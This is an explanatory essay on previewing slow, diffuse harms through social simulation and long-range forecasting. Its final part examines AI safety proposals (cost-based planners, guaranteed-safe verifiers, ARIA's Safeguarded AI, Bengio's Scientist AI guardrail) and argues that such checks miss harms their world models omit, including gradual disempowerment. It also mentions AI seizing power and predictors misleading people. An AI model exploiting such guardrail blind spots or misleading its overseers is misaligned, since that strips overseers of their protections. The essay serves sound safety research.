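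MiroFish, a program that forecasts by running a social simulation, scored 63.1, while the language model it was built on scored 63.4 by itself. Simulating a population therefore doesn't automatically improve a forecast. This test covered only one simulator with one underlying model, so it doesn't rule out better simulators.

### Replaying a world with one thing changed

History happens once, so SocietyBench can't show whether a model knows what a different decision would have caused. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, get round this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations trade, form alliances and fight. They built 475 game worlds with 3 to 10 civilizations each. Language models read reports from a game and did three kinds of task:

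- forecast quantities and events, typically 60 to 300 turns ahead;
- work out hidden facts, such as how aggressive each civilization is or how often disasters strike;
- predict the effect of a change, such as removing cities or adding money to a treasury.

For the last task, the researchers ran a saved game forward with and without the change. They also made placebo changes that should have had almost no effect.

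The overall score runs from 0 for simple baselines to 100 for an estimated ceiling. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of eleven models, at 29.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.7. With tools and a manual of the game's rules and typical patterns, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.2.

Predicting the size of an effect was the weakest skill. The measure is

capture = 1 − (total error in predicted effects) ÷ (total size of real effects)

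If a change adds 10 soldiers and a model predicts 25, the error is 15 and capture is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. Predicting no effect gives 0. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below 0, so they would have done better by predicting no change. Most guessed the direction of an effect better than chance, and the best was right 65 percent of the time. But their forecasts moved about as much for placebo changes as for real ones. A consequence preview based on such a model would show harmless plans causing large effects, and a reviewer would soon learn to ignore it.

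The version with the manual reached a capture of +0.13, so part of the problem is missing knowledge of how the world works. The manual drew on 447 other game worlds, whereas city planners don't have that many copies of a city to learn from. Skill at ordinary forecasting was also a poor predictor of other skills. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities but did slightly worse than chance at working out civilizations' characters. Li, Yu and colleagues found that overall scores correlated with results on real-world forecasting tests, though each comparison included only four to six models. They add that good scores do not validate policy advice for human societies.

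### Simulated people and measured people

Many simulations have never been compared with real people. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test that scores simulated policymakers against the historical record, cites a review of 35 studies, 15 of which judged their simulations only by whether the behaviour looked plausible.

The existing comparisons are encouraging for simple settings. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists the checks that earlier studies made. One of those studies, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), had GPT-4 play the participants in 70 preregistered American survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, where 1 is perfect. But the simulated people answered questions alone and did not affect one another. A high correlation can also hide errors in the size of the effects,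 because tripling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

When people interact, a simulation can get the total right for the wrong reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared simulated groups with a human experiment on cooperation in a network, and warns that a model can reproduce the group's overall path yet be inadequate for designing an intervention. Suppose delays cut bus trips by 10 percent, either because one rider in ten has bought a car or because everyone rides a little less often. The ridership figures are the same, but clearing the vans out of the bus lane would restore ridership much faster in the second case.

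A larger simulation does not solve this. If 1,000 simulated people answer a yes-or-no question independently and split about evenly, chance moves the result by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.0016 points for a billion people. But if the language model's answers are biased five points towards "yes", the result is five points off at either size. Guan and colleagues ran an opinion simulation with a billion people five times, and the share holding each opinion varied by at most 0.006 percent of its average. This precision is not evidence of accuracy. In another of their experiments, two language models playing the same kinds of people differed clearly in how much they trusted strangers with money.

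Newer studies use stricter checks. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) applies equivalence tests, which require researchers to show that the gap between simulated and human behaviour is smaller than a stated tolerance. An ordinary test can miss a gap because the sample is small. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares simulated people only with human findings that have held up in follow-up research.

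### Plausible people in the wrong surroundings

Li and Tao object that researchers mostly check whether simulated people sound realistic, although a policy forecast depends on whether they decide as real people would. They also object to treating society as a set of conversations. Much behaviour depends on prices, enforcement, default options and what a platform shows its users. If a policy works by changing one of these, a simulation made entirely of conversations can represent the change only as an extra line in each simulated person's instructions.

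That extra line can create an error too, because it assumes people know information just because it exists. If the designers tell every simulated rider that the agency may cut the route, thousands may protest, but in a real city most riders might find out from a notice at the stop after the decision.

One reply is that better simulated people will eventually produce realistic societies, a view Li and Tao attribute to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They answer that even perfectly realistic people would behave misleadingly under the wrong rules. The result from *Artificial Institutions* supports them, since changing only the rules greatly altered outcomes. Another reply is that writing out all the rules brings back the rigid models that language models were meant to improve on. Li and Tao accept this tension but argue that leaving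 the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and scheduling, where nobody can inspect them. Their argument seems right for institutions with written rules, such as a bus agency, but it is less helpful for customs that nobody knows how to write down.

*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu et al., 2025) focuses more on the simulated minds. Language models tend to give everyone in a demographic group the same stereotyped voice, and groups of simulated people tend to agree too easily. In one of the paper's examples, simulated coastal residents, rural residents and low-income renters discuss compulsory flood insurance. They all agree on one subsidy plan for the sake of "equity" and "resilience", and nobody mentions that people might lose their homes. This is a serious flaw in a simulation meant to predict diffuse harm, because the people who would be hurt are represented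 but never object.

As a remedy, Li, Wu and colleagues propose interviewing real people and turning each person's reasoning into a network of causes. In their illustration about surveillance cameras, making the cameras' use more transparent lowers the probability that a person worries about privacy from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability that they oppose the cameras from 0.7 to 0.2. A reviewer could trace each step, although the paper does not test whether real people change their minds this way. Li, Wu and colleagues also consider the objection that real people are inconsistent and make up reasons afterwards. They reply that human contradictions usually have causes a simulation could represent, while a language model's may have none. The distinction is fair, but a simulation doesn't always need faithful reasoning. Knowing how many people leave after a given delay may be enough to forecast ridership.

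### An effect that has never happened

A company might want to know what a bus agency will do when vans regularly block its lanes, although no agency has faced this before. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) separates studies that reproduce known human effects from simulations of new ones, which often have no human data for comparison. Nothing can validate the new effect directly before it occurs. Several checks could still expose a bad simulation:

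- **Test the parts.** Cities have records of how riders respond to delays, and agencies have records of which routes they cut and why.
- **Hide a past case.** The simulation should reproduce a similar decision from another city, with names and dates changed as in SocietyBench.
- **Make a placebo change.** Repainting the vans should not affect the route. The results from CivWorldBench suggest that many models would fail this check.
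- **Vary what shouldn't matter.** Li and Tao recommend repeating the comparison with different random seeds and reworded prompts. If the route survives in half of these versions, the company doesn't have a forecast.

A simulation that passes all four can still be wrong. Suppose past delays never exceeded five minutes, and each minute of delay drove away 1 percent of riders. One simulation continues this pattern indefinitely. Another follows it up to ten minutes, after which a third of riders buy cars. Both fit the records, but for a twelve-minute delay the first predicts a loss of 12 percent and the second at least 33 percent. Only new evidence, such as a trial on a few streets with the forecasts written down beforehand, can show which is right. Even after a trial, the agency might respond differently to the full policy, especially if it sees the forecast (as with the newspaper's forecast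 of a bank run).

### Summarising ten thousand simulated lives

Suppose a simulation does pass, and it covers 10,000 residents of a district where vans may stop in bus lanes. Faster deliveries save 9,000 people a minute a day. The other 1,000 ride the bus. Of these, 950 lose ten minutes, and 50 miss a connection and lose fifty. Every line of this table is a correct summary of the same run:

| Summary | Result per day |
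|---|---|
| Average resident | Loses 18 seconds |
| Median resident | Gains 1 minute |
| Average bus rider | Loses 12 minutes |
| Average rider who misses a connection | Loses 50 minutes |

An average is useful for comparing total harms and benefits, but it hides who is harmed. Results by group show this if someone has picked the right groups. A computer could search through hundreds of groups, but at the usual 5 percent threshold, about five in every hundred unaffected groups would, by chance, appear to have changed. It is safer to name the main groups before the run and confirm any surprising results in a new one. A search also can't find the 50 people in the last row if the simulation has no riders with connections to catch.

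Individual stories help a reviewer understand what a number means. For example, a fifty-minute delay might make a parent reach the nursery after it closes. But a random sample of five residents has only a 2.5 percent chance of including anyone who missed a connection, and a vivid story chosen by hand could make a rare problem look common. Each story therefore needs a label stating how many people it represents.

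Building on DSWM's output, a program could combine these summaries by grouping simulated people with similar outcomes and showing each group's size, average loss and one typical story. DSWM keeps its largest groups and puts the others in a leftover group without a description, which would hide the 50 worst-off riders here. For a safety review, the program should rank groups by loss per person as well as by size.

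The display also has to separate differences between people from differences between runs. In one simulation, the same 50 of 10,000 residents might lose 50 minutes in every run, while in another, all 10,000 might lose 50 minutes, but only in one run out of 200. Both add 15 seconds to the average loss. A city could compensate 50 known people or give them an earlier bus, but it would need an emergency plan for a small chance that the whole district comes to a halt.

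## Forecasts of slow political, economic and personal change

A simulated city can help a reviewer only if somebody can predict slow social change. Evidence on whether anybody can is scarce, partly because a 25-year forecast takes 25 years to check. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to score. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if the agency that kept the relevant statistics stops collecting them.

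### Bombs and borders, 1988 to 2022

One set of long-range forecasts was precise enough to score. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) evaluated predictions from 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully check until 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes through secession, war or negotiation.

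The study counted people as experts if the topic was a large part of their professional work, which gave it 15 nuclear experts across the two years and nine border experts. The researchers chose outcomes that change slowly but do sometimes change. Over 25 years, change occurred on 12 percent of nuclear questions and 23 percent of border questions.

The main measure of accuracy was the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25.

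| Average Brier score | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Always forecasting the true rate of change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Always forecasting no change | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The third row is a demanding benchmark because it uses the true rate, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Both groups still beat this benchmark on both topics over 25 years, so long-range forecasts can show some skill. But expertise helped only with nuclear weapons, and errors about borders grew 2.5 times as fast over time as errors about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues think a likely reason is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while researchers know less about what makes borders change.

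For a reviewer who wants warnings, the probabilities are more useful than the scores. Experts gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that did go nuclear within 25 years and 9 percent to those that did not. Border experts gave an average of only 37 percent to the borders that changed, so they typically expected those borders not to change.

The study was small and rushed, with about a minute for each country, and three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) account for every nuclear success. The answer scale also went up in steps of 10 percentage points, and people had to round anything closer to zero than to 10 percent down to zero. This is a bad way to record slow risks. If a harm has probability p each year, independently of other years, its probability over T years is

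1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

A 1 percent annual risk compounds to 4.9 percent over five years, which a forecaster would have had to write as zero, but to 22 percent over 25 years.

The Brier score also penalizes missed disasters only lightly. When a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance scores 0.98, only slightly worse than the 0.81 of one who gave it 10 percent. Under a logarithmic score, −ln(f), which Tetlock and colleagues recommend for catastrophes, they score 4.6 and 2.3. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent, and the others at 13 percent. The experts scored better because no such attack happened, but a single attack would have reversed the ranking.

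### Predicting the lives of 15-year-olds

Countries are few and closely watched. Delayed harms mostly happen to ordinary people, whose lives may be harder to predict. The Fragile Families Challenge tested this with a study that had followed thousands of American children since their births around 2000. As Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe, researchers received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

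- the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance);
- whether the family had been evicted, and how much material hardship it suffered;
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

The organisers released the outcomes for half the families so that teams could train their models, and used the rest for scoring. Many of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions used machine learning. The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions.

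The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only 11 percent smaller than it would be without any data about the family. With an R² of 0.05, it is 2.5 percent smaller.

The best of the complicated models were only slightly more accurate than a simple one that used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself or something close to it when the child was 9. Many were less accurate. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that a better method would not have helped much. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were largest for the families that experienced the event. When the harm is eviction, those are the families it is most important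 for a preview to identify.

### What better data could fix

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They divide the error into two parts:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose children with identical records have an average grade of 3.0, the model predicts 2.8 and one child gets 2.0. Removing the learning error would raise the prediction to 3.0, which would still be a full point wrong for this child.

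The interviews suggested several reasons why children who look similar in survey data end up with different grades. Bella's father died after the last survey used for prediction, and her mother became depressed. For one term, Charles did his online schooling in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grades fell to 1.75 when the best model had predicted 3.15. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, which no survey recorded. Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option available but didn't show that her mother sometimes threw her out.

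| Source of error | Would more families help? | Would more or better questions help? |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the last survey (Bella, Charles) | No | No |
| Facts that nobody recorded (Lola) | No | Yes |
| Answers that were too coarse (Hennessey) | No | Yes |
| Learning error | Yes | It could get worse |

As the last cell shows, collecting more data is not a complete answer, because each new question multiplies the number of possible kinds of family. A model with only 1,000 yes-or-no facts and their pairwise combinations has 500,500 quantities to estimate, but the Challenge had grades for 2,121 children.

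"Irreducible" here means irreducible for this particular task. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to treating the division between reducible and irreducible error as fixed, since research keeps removing error at different speeds. A survey at age 14 would have recorded the death of Bella's father. This is a reason to update a preview's forecast after approval, while someone can still change the plan.

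A newer contest tested whether far more data would help. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) had 147 researchers predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some used government records covering about 6 million people, and others trained on a survey with known outcomes for fewer than 1,000 people. The best model using the records correctly identified 64 percent of those who had a child, and 55 percent of the people it flagged had one. The best survey model identified 66 percent and was right about 91 percent of those it flagged. These figures are hard to compare directly because births were more common in the survey group, but the records model was no better when both models predicted for the same people.

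The survey had an advantage over the records because it included a question about whether people wanted a child. Most of the survey models did worse than a simple model that used only the answer to that question. On the records, a language model and another neural network trained on life histories did slightly worse than an older method. Adding people beyond about 100,000 brought only marginal gains.

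Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. A model with perfect data on everyone's age, partnership and intentions would still have missed between 1 and 17 percent of the births, depending on how many births come from failed contraception. The best survey model missed 34 percent, so better information could reduce the error but not eliminate it.

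### Machine forecasters catch up

Language models can draw on far more than one survey, and they have become very good at forecasting news events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of humans and bots on questions from May to August 2026 on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically a tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four professionals still ranked above every bot individually.

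In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against people with exceptional forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they could not compete.

These results are good evidence that a machine can give sensible probabilities for events a few months away, and for far more events than any team of people could forecast. A preview could use such forecasts for near-term steps towards a slow harm, such as whether a bus agency will announce a service review by the spring.

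Tests of language models' forecasts provide much less evidence about forecasts decades ahead. Nobody can score a model's forecasts for 2051 until then, and the 1997 questions are a poor substitute because a model has probably read the answers. Accuracy also tends to fall as forecasts look further ahead. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that forecasts from both language models and prediction markets improve as an event approaches, although several models beat the markets when the event was still far off. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) used language models to combine economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank. The models improved on a simple average one year ahead, but the advantage weakened at two years and was often no longer statistically significant.

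Matching the best human forecasters is also a limited achievement where they forecast poorly. A machine that equalled Tetlock's border experts would still have given most of the changes less than a 50% chance.

### Predicting an event and predicting an effect

Most forecasting questions are about what will happen, but a reviewer needs to know what difference the plan will make, so even a perfect record on Metaculus would not be enough. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) uses the standard notation, in which Y(1) is the outcome with the action, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Observers can see whether a bus route closes after vans start using its lane, but not whether it would have closed anyway.

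Suppose a forecaster studies 200 bus routes, and delivery vans stop in the bus lanes on half of them. Vans mostly go to busy streets, where buses are full and agencies rarely close routes.

| | Busy streets | Quiet streets | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vans | 90 routes, 12% close | 10 routes, 42% close | 15% close |
| Without vans | 10 routes, 10% close | 90 routes, 40% close | 37% close |

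On either kind of street, vans raise the risk of closure by 2 percentage points. A forecaster who looks only at the last column will give a route with vans a 15 percent chance of closing and a route without them 37 percent. Both forecasts will be accurate on average. But the difference between them suggests that vans cut the risk by 22 points, so a company might send more vans into bus lanes to keep bus routes open.

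The forecaster can correct this mistake by separating busy streets from quiet ones. In real data, streets may also differ in ways that nobody has recorded, so the safest remedy is to assign vans to streets at random. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tests forecasting models by comparing the effect a model predicts after seeing ordinary records with the effect it predicts after seeing randomised data. It calls the difference the confounding gap. A gap of zero is not enough to pass, because a model that ignores the action also has a gap of zero.

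Simulated worlds allow a more direct test. Like CivWorldBench, which replays strategy games, *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) runs a game with and without a change. In a small pilot, telling Claude Opus 4.5 about a change of government made its forecasts much less accurate, while a placebo statement made almost no difference.

An action's average effect can sometimes be easier to predict than individual outcomes. Nobody could predict which children in the Fragile Families study would get good grades, but an experiment could still measure tutoring's effect on the average grade. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, an experiment with about 770 children in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 points. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate group averages well even when individuals vary widely.

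This makes diffuse harm easier to preview. A forecaster may be wrong about most of the 20,000 delayed riders and still be nearly right about their total delay, provided the errors are not all in the same direction. The route closure is harder to forecast because it depends on one agency's decision, so there are no individual errors to average out.

### Previews with a wide spread

A preview of the van company's rule should therefore show forecasts with and without the rule, each as a range with a stated confidence level. "Riders lose between 250 and 450 hours a day" is more honest than "333 hours". Over many forecasts, about 80 percent of a forecaster's 80 percent ranges should contain the true value, and people can check this on short-term forecasts long before the slow ones come due.

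Where events could go in quite different directions, a single range hides too much, and named scenarios are clearer. These figures are invented:

| Over the next five years | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The route keeps its timetable | 65% | 73% |
| The agency runs fewer buses | 20% | 15% |
| The agency closes the route | 15% | 12% |

As with the seller's two prices, a forecast that gave only the most likely event would be the same in both columns. The comparison shows a three-point rise in the risk of closure. That rise is much less certain than it appears from either column, so it needs its own range, perhaps from 1 to 10 points.

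A forecast with a wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose riders would lose 100,000 hours if the route closed. The rule's expected loss from closure is then between 1,000 and 10,000 hours. If the rule saves customers 500 hours, the reviewer can reject it without a more precise forecast. If it saves 5,000, the decision depends on where in the range the true value falls, and a trial on a few streets may be worth waiting for. Lundberg and colleagues similarly advise decision makers to care less about accuracy for its own sake and more about whether a prediction leads to better outcomes.

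The preview also needs a list of what nobody assessed, such as crowding on neighbouring routes, riders who lose their jobs, and anything after five years. It should include the reason for each omission, because a missing variable calls for a different model, while missing data may call for an experiment. The list can include only omissions that somebody noticed, so the preview should also include who compiled it and whether they consulted any bus riders.

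## Proposals to make AI safe by checking plans against a world model

SafePred blocks an action when a language model judges its predicted consequences too risky, but there is no guarantee that the judgement is right. Other proposals aim for stronger protection. One builds the avoidance of harm into the planner, another requires a mathematical guarantee that a system is safe, and a third has a separate AI system with no goals estimate the probability of harm. Each depends on a world model, so all of them can fail to prevent a harm that the model leaves out.

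### Safety costs inside the planner

LeCun (2022), then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent that plans by minimising a predicted cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the design as six connected modules, including a world model, an actor that searches for a sequence of actions, and a cost module that scores predicted states. In slides on the same design, LeCun (2023) calls this score "discomfort".

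The cost has two parts. Designers build in the intrinsic cost, which training can't change. The critic is a trained network that estimates the intrinsic costs still to come. In simplified notation,

cost(s) = u₁·I₁(s) + u₂·I₂(s) + … + critic(s)

For the delivery van, I₁ might measure how close it comes to a pedestrian and I₂ how much energy it uses. The weights u₁ and u₂ set their relative importance, and another module, the configurator, can adjust the cost for each task. The costs apply during the search, so the planner avoids harmful plans before a reviewer would see them.

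The designers therefore define harm with formulas that a computer can evaluate on a predicted state. As with the truck's oil, they can't penalise riders' lost time if the state contains no riders. The critic predicts costs beyond the end of the rollout, which should help with delayed harm, but it learns to predict only the built-in costs. It could learn that a certain manoeuvre often leads to a crash later, but it couldn't learn that blocked lanes lead to route cuts unless a built-in cost registered those cuts.

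LeCun's world model handles uncertainty by allowing several possible futures for one action. The built-in costs resemble basic drives such as pain and hunger, and they suit physical dangers. But nobody yet knows how to write a reliable formula over the model's latent state for a rule like "don't weaken public transport."

### Guaranteed safe AI

A car that drives a million miles without help has given some evidence that it is safe. But human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them, and the old evidence would no longer apply. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use this example to argue that tests alone are not enough for safety-critical systems. They would combine three components:

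- a **world model**, which also represents its own uncertainty;
- a **safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy π in a world model m, and the verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, m). If ψ is the probability that a van injures someone within a year, the system might pass when the verifier shows that this probability is below 1 in 100,000.

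The model must cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should express society's view of acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. They also sketch a definition of harm. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default, and a different event would have led to a better one. The choice of default matters a great deal for diffuse harm. If the default is a bus up to five minutes late, a one-minute delay to an otherwise punctual bus harms none of the van company's 20,000 riders. If the default is a punctual bus, it harms all of them. (Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.)

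People are hard to predict, so the model can include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier can check the plan against all of them. This works well for collisions, since a plan can be safe whether a pedestrian stops or keeps walking, but it works badly for the bus route. The agency might cut the route even if no van enters the lane, so a verifier that considers everything the agency might do would reject every plan. To get a useful answer, someone has to estimate how likely the agency is to react to the vans, which requires the social knowledge that the set of behaviours was meant to replace.

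The framework covers social effects, but not to its highest standard of proof. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a system to combine rigorous models of its own machinery with weaker models of the social world. Most of their worked examples concern software, machines or medicine, such as translating computer code or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme now aims for

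ARIA, a British government research funder, is testing some of these ideas in a £59 million programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The first plan, from 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

The programme has largely dropped its second aim. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, explains that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building open-source tools for modelling and verification. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

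The method suits cybersecurity because a program's possible behaviours follow from its code and hardware, so a verifier can check a precise claim about them. Ammann points to the seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers while running on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

The programme also lists epidemiology and macroeconomics as possible later uses. Ammann writes that for scientific models like these, the target may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A model can be free of contradictions and still leave out the bus riders. The programme has separate research questions about how affected people could help choose specifications and how to avoid leaving others to bear the harms of AI. The verification tools don't resolve these questions.

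### An AI that estimates harm

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability is too high.

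People would write the rule in ordinary language, without first having to turn it into a formula. If the rule forbids harm to the public, the system could consider one interpretation that counts only injuries and another that also counts lost time. Bengio and colleagues explicitly include long-term harm. A user can avoid forecasts that change what they predict, like the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, by asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

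The system handles uncertainty by keeping many theories at once. Suppose it has three theories about vans in a bus lane:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of a route cut if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Riders tolerate short delays | 60% | 1% |
| Some riders leave | 30% | 5% |
| Riders leave and the agency reacts strongly | 10% | 40% |

The weighted average is 6.1 percent, so a guardrail with a limit of 10 percent would allow the plan. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a more cautious rule that uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory. Here that estimate is 40 percent, so the guardrail would block the plan.

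The cautious rule ranks theories by probability to decide which are plausible. It keeps a theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. The third theory has 10 percent of the total, so it counts if α is 5 percent but not if α is 20 percent. The 2024 paper proves that with a small enough α, the highest estimate is very unlikely to be below the true risk. The proof requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a starting probability above zero. It also treats harm as something that either happens or doesn't, so someone would have to decide how many lost minutes count as harm.

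*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the predictor would have no reason to mislead people, because training would never reward it for what its answers cause. As *AI Safety* (2026) explains, the dataset would also record a company's claim that its product is safe as evidence that the company said so, not as proof of safety. But the guarantee covers only a predictor that hides danger through many coordinated errors, not mistakes caused by missing data, which are the more likely problem for the bus route.

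The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the log-odds of harm from acting with those from abstaining, where the odds are p/(1 − p). For example, a limit might allow an action to at most double the odds of harm. If vans raise the probability of a route closure from 12 to 15 percent, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3, and the plan passes. If a plan raises the probability of a disaster from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, the odds rise tenfold and the guardrail blocks it. This makes sense for rare catastrophes, but it allows larger increases in the probability of harms that are already common.

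### Why a guarantee says nothing about an unmodeled harm

All these checks use the model's description of the future, so a plan can pass them and still cause a harm that the description leaves out.

1. Divide the real world into x, which is everything the model describes, and h, which is 1 if the unmodeled harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. For the van, x is the traffic on the street, and h is 1 if the agency cuts the bus route.
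2. Imagine two worlds in which x behaves exactly as the model predicts. In world A, h is always 0. In world B, h becomes 1 whenever the company lets its vans use the bus lane.
3. The verifier sees only the policy and the model, which are the same in both cases. It therefore reaches the same result in both, such as "the probability of harm is at most 1 percent in every modeled future".
4. This result is true of the modeled harms in both worlds. The probability of a route cut is 0 in world A and 100 percent in world B.
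5. Any limit on route cuts that followed from the guarantee would have to hold in both worlds. The only such limit is 100 percent, which excludes nothing.

A stricter proof would not help, since the argument still applies if the verifier shows that the modeled harm is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement that the model cover all relevant effects does not solve the problem either, because "relevant" means relevant to the specification. If the specification mentions only injuries, a model that leaves out bus riders can fully meet the requirement.

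An extra assumption can extend the guarantee. If we assume that vans can cause route cuts only by stopping in bus lanes, a proof that they never stop there also rules out route cuts caused by vans. But someone has to suspect the harm already to add that assumption.

### Proofs about the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that even physical guarantees will be much weaker than the word "proof" suggests. A proof applies to a set of symbols, and whether those symbols match the world is a separate, empirical question. Predicting how a molecule will affect a person, for example, would require an enormous amount of precise information about that person's body. Dickson therefore expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

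Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even a perfect model of physics couldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They give three replies to the wider objection that the world is too complex to model:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier then takes into account.
- An AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself show that accurate models are possible.
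- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly.

The last reply is persuasive. A bus rider can read a list of variables and ask why riders aren't on it, which is much harder to do with a neural network's latent state. The second reply is weaker for side effects, because a planner can reach its goal every time with a model that is wrong about oil, as in the leaking truck example. Similarly, a company's AI could run deliveries very well without modeling what happens to the buses.

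### Losing influence one acceptable step at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a harm that could occur even if every plan passed its check and no AI system seized power. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do more of this work at lower cost, each organisation has a reason to replace people, and those that hold back are at a disadvantage against their competitors. As organisations come to need people less, people lose ways of influencing them. These losses can reinforce one another, for example when firms with few workers use their wealth to shape laws.

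A bus agency might first let an AI system answer complaints, then write timetables, then set the budget. If each change saves money and improves the service, an accurate preview of it would show that. Ten years later, the agency may have nobody who understands the timetable well enough to overrule it.

Adding "human influence" to the model would not be enough, even if someone could measure it. Suppose the specification allows any step that reduces influence by no more than 1 percent. After 200 steps that each remove 1 percent of what remains, about 13 percent of the original influence is left, although no step broke the rule. A limit on the total loss since a fixed date would prevent this, much as the initial baseline solved the problem of the open door.

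The argument's main weakness is that people have sources of power besides their work. They can vote, own shares and go to court, though it is unclear how much these would still achieve in an economy that hardly needed human labour. Ammann co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the Safeguarded AI thesis raises the same concern, as a question about how institutions could adopt verified AI without losing the channels through which people keep those institutions in line with human interests. A proof about one AI system can't answer that question, because the question is about the institutions that use a verifier.

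### Four replies and the gaps they close

Supporters of these methods can respond in four ways, all of which can help when the model includes the right variables but their values or effects are uncertain. These responses help with a missing variable only under certain conditions.

| Reply | Uncertainty about known variables | A missing variable |
|---|---|---|
| Use the method only in bounded domains | Reduces it | Helps if the boundary contains the effects as well as the actions |
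| Keep several world models | Represents it | Helps if at least one model has the variable |
| Act cautiously where the models disagree | Allows for it | Doesn't help if every model lacks the variable |
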